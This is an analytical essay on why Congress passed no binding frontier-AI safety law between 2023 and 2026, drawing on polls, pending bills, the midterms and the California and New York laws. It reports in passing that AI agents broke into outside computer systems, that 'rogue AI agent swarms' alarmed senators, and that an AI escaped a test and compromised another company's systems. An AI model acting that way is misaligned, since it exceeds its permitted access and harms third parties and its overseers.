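The claim that safety advocates made mistakes is fairly well supported. They had no short bill to offer when staffers asked for one, and nearly all of them failed to endorse a cheap, uncontroversial measure on DNA screening. They could easily have avoided both mistakes at the time. The executive order is harder to judge. It gave advocates a reporting rule immediately but lost them some Republican goodwill. If Congress had only a 3 to 5 percent chance of passing a binding law, accepting a rule that might last one presidential term was reasonable. It looks like a mistake only if advocates could have won Congress over, which is disputed.

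The claim that Congress would probably have passed a law without these mistakes needs much stronger evidence. It requires a chance above 50 percent, and even the most favorable of these scenarios falls well short of that. Still, if better advocacy would have raised the chance from 5 to 20 percent, the mistakes lowered it by 15 percentage points, a serious loss for people who believed that the stakes included human extinction.

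## Whether stronger public alarm would have been enough

A bigger campaign in 2023 would have worked largely by making voters and members of Congress worry more about AI. By the autumn of 2026, events had produced much of that worry. AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, employees of the leading companies were warning that their own products threatened humanity, and most Americans wanted the government to step in. Congress still had not passed a binding statute by early December, which counts against the explanation that it failed to act in 2023 because too few people were paying attention. The comparison is imperfect, though, because other conditions had also changed since 2023, and some of those changes made a law harder to pass.

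### How much more alarmed people were

Polls that repeat a question give the best evidence of a change in public opinion. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* reported in March 2026 that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 30 percent were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024.

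Neither comparison goes back to 2023, when fear of catastrophe was already common. That May, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that most Americans thought AI could threaten civilization. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The questions differ, so the 12-point gap is only a rough measure of change, but it suggests that alarm grew.

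Demand for regulation was strong in both parties. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. A 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53 percent of Republicans. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 percent to 22 percent, though the institute campaigns for such rules.

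Few politicians had reason to fear losing their seats over AI safety, however. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reported that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign. Data centers featured in some major races, but voters can object to a data center without having a view on how companies should test their models. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67 percent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The weakness in public support visible in 2023 had persisted.

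One count found 40 members of Congress, about 7 percent of the 535, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used a different test, found roughly 20 who took artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, with no partisan pattern among them. It used one AI model to search for every member's public statements and another to score them, a method it acknowledges is noisy.

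These members were speaking much more bluntly. After hearing testimony on superintelligence, the South Dakota Republican Dusty Johnson said it had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a House roundtable described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". *What Washington Says About AGI* describes Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as concerned only about losing the race to China. By October 2026 he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

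### September 2026

In early September 2026, several current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees publicly voiced fears about the existential risks of their companies' products. Members of both parties responded within days. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill for federal testing of advanced models. The two wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill as early as the next week.

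The leaders who controlled the floor were unmoved. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Speaker Johnson said the next day that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He said they should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Johnson was answering the strictest proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wanted to ban AI that surpasses human cognition; most of the bills before Congress did not propose a moratorium. Solender reported that Johnson planned no action on AI before a six-week recess that would last until after the election.

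Senate Republicans were less dismissive, but they did not treat AI as urgent. Thune, by then majority leader, was working with Klobuchar on a successor to their 2024 bill and told reporters "we'll see" whether it gained any support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not see any proposal getting a vote. Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, the day after Trump's posts, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

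John Kennedy, the Louisiana senator whose question prompted Altman to propose licensing in 2023, later planned to ask for unanimous consent on a narrower bill. It would require AI companies to build a kill switch that they would control themselves. According to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he thought anything broader was certainly impossible before the midterms and probably impossible in the lame-duck session too.

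The other talks, between Cruz and Klobuchar, had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, said that without agreement between the parties any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, and that he was "frustrated by that." Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. She opposed a light-touch bill and would not accept preemption in exchange for a weak federal standard.

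The House had the same bottleneck as in 2024. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer but none had reached the floor. Lack of floor time does not fully explain this. Broadband Breakfast also carried an Associated Press report that the House had passed a bill the day before asking state regulators to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need. Leaders could find time for an AI-related bill when it dealt with household electricity costs and put no duties on model developers.

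### The midterms and the new bills

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, reported that they had won at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats. The new members take office in January 2027, so Johnson and Thune still controlled the floor in December. Democrats nevertheless began publishing the bills they wanted to pass.

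The table lists the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 that would regulate frontier developers. None had become law by early December, and all will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control | Sponsors asking for a vote, September |
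| Thune–Klobuchar successor bill | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D), working with Ted Cruz (R) | Build on their 2024 accountability bill | Talks stalled, September |
| Kill-switch bills | John Kennedy (R) in the Senate; Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) in the House | Require a way to shut a model down; the House bill also lets Homeland Security order a shutdown | No House floor vote by mid-September |
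| Superintelligence ban | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Ban models that surpass human cognition | No timetable for a vote, September |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (D) | Have independent bodies evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones | New version, late 2026 |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Announced, December |
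| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Put government evaluators inside companies, set binding standards and widen liability | Discussion draft, December |

The last three are much more ambitious than anything that reached a committee vote in 2024. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would set up a full licensing system, which Hawley and Blumenthal never turned into a bill in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Alarm had clearly changed what members were willing to propose, and it had led to finished bill text, which advocates lacked in 2023.

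Public alarm had not produced an agreement between the parties. The FRONTIER Act began as a bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed in June, which would have preempted state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many Democrats considered the preemption unacceptable. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not a sponsor, though Trahan says they are still talking. Of the three newest bills, only SAFE has a Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Adam Thierer, the critic of regulation who had testified against Biden's order, said in October that there would be no compromise until Cantwell was serious about preemption.

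The companies' support also weakened once there was text to discuss. In October, POLITICO published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Anthropic had long presented itself as the company most willing to accept regulation, so its draft supports the earlier suspicion that Altman's 2023 endorsement of licensing might not have survived a finished bill.

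From January, Democrats will need about six Republican senators for cloture, compared with nine in 2023. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee, and Johnson will no longer be Speaker. The remaining obstacle is Trump's veto. If every member votes and every Democrat votes to override, an override will take about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, predicts that the threat of a veto will push Congress toward light rules.

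A veto is likely, but it is not certain because Trump's administration has been tightening its own informal oversight. It gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current approach to releases into law. Trump may sign such a bill for that reason, or he may decide that he does not need one.

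### The 99–1 vote against a moratorium

The most lopsided vote on AI in these years came before the alarm of 2026. In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws on AI. Cruz prepared a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. State attorneys general, child safety groups and 17 Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect Tennessee's law against AI imitations of musicians, negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

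Advocates of regulation can rightly cite this vote as proof that the industry does not control Congress, but the margin exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision once it had clearly lost. The spending bill needed only a simple majority under a special budget procedure, but Republicans had 53 senators and no Democratic support, so a few defectors could have endangered the whole bill.

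Blocking the ban also required no agreement about what should replace it. Blackburn cared about musicians and children, some Democrats about discrimination or catastrophic risk, and governors about their own powers, but they could all support deleting it. To enact a federal safety law, the same people would have had to agree on a regulator, a threshold, penalties and what would happen to state laws. The vote is good evidence that a broad coalition could defeat a measure the industry wanted, but almost no evidence that the coalition could have passed one of its own, which it did not do in the following 17 months.

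### California and New York

Two states passed the kind of law that Congress did not. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as Biden's order. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's similar RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

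Both laws are binding, belong on the mandatory reporting rung, and came well before the warnings of September 2026. California and New York passed them with only moderate public concern, while much greater concern was not enough to produce a binding federal law. The obvious difference is that Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state, so no Republican leader could stop the bills, and neither legislature needs 60 percent of its upper house to end debate.

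Control by one party still did not guarantee that a bill would become law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, followed the advice of an expert group Newsom had appointed and returned with a bill that dropped the liability provisions and relied on disclosure. Hochul would not sign New York's bill until it was changed to be closer to California's. Both governors had real objections and the sponsors met them. Advocates hoped to deal with Republican leaders in Congress the same way.

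These are also two of the most Democratic states in the country, and state legislators do not have to worry much about an arms race with China. Democrats in Washington had no comparable chance after ChatGPT appeared. Their House majority ended on 3 January 2023, about five weeks after its release, and even before then they needed Republican votes in the Senate. The state laws show that a light reporting duty was politically realistic once few opponents could block it, but not that Congress was willing to pass one.

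### How closely 2026 resembles 2023

Judging 2023 by 2026 requires allowing for differences that work in both directions. By 2026 the danger was easier to see, more members of Congress understood it, and sponsors had written bills. In 2023 a member had to imagine an AI system escaping from a test, but by 2026 the office of Representative George Whitesides of California could cite a real escape, in which the AI compromised another company's systems, when it announced a bill on AI research inside the labs. The safety movement had also gained some of the outside allies it lacked in 2023, including consumer groups and a conservative institute for family policy. These changes should have made a law easier to pass in 2026.

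In other ways it was harder. The president opposed regulation, and his party's leaders in Congress had little reason to defy him shortly before an election. State laws now existed, so no federal bill could avoid the dispute over preemption. The industry was also spending far more on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favored light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Members now had to consider how a vote on AI might affect their reelection.

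Public alarm could have helped a bill a great deal within Congress and still have left it unlikely to become law if the president was hostile. Under the probabilities used earlier for a separate bill, more support at every stage in Congress gave it a 13.2 percent chance of becoming law, assuming a 0.9 chance that the president would sign it. If the chance of a signature is only 0.3, the total falls to 4.4 percent, not far above the starting guess of 2.7 percent.

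That defense of the attention theory has a weakness, because no safety bill reached Trump's desk. The bills stalled where they had in 2024, with the Speaker and in bipartisan Senate negotiations. Johnson may have been following Trump in September 2026, but he and Scalise had already resisted new duties on developers in the spring and summer of 2024, when Biden was president and would have signed a modest bill. Cruz also blocked the institute bill that year. Several people who would not act under mild pressure in 2024 still would not act under much heavier pressure in 2026, and the simplest explanation is that their objections had little to do with public alarm. A defender of the theory could reply that Trump already dominated the party by 2024 and had promised to cancel Biden's order, so his influence cannot be fully separated from theirs in either year.

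The loudest warnings also came late, about eight weeks before an election, and the House was away for most of that time. Advocates in 2023 had longer, with 18 months between Altman's testimony and the lame-duck session. Eight weeks can still be enough when leaders want a law, since Congress passed the final Sarbanes–Oxley bill 30 days after WorldCom's admission.

The incidents of 2026 frightened people, but they killed nobody and, unlike the WorldCom scandal, did not bankrupt a major company. Solender observes that the parties now cooperate mostly after crises, citing the laws passed after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. Congress has not yet faced a disaster caused by AI, so Green-Lowe's plan to have a bill ready for one remains untested. The events of 2026 are therefore strong evidence that more polls, hearings and warnings would not have been enough in 2023, but they barely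 count against the idea that a catastrophe would have been enough.

They are even weaker evidence about whether a narrow reporting rule could have passed with a willing president and no state laws in the way, because those conditions did not recur. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will have sympathetic leaders in both chambers but face a hostile president. If it quickly sends Trump a binding bill with Republican votes, the case that Johnson and Cruz were the main obstacle in 2024 will look much stronger. If Democrats cannot win over six Republican senators even then, a friendlier Speaker would probably not have been enough to pass a bill in 2023 either.
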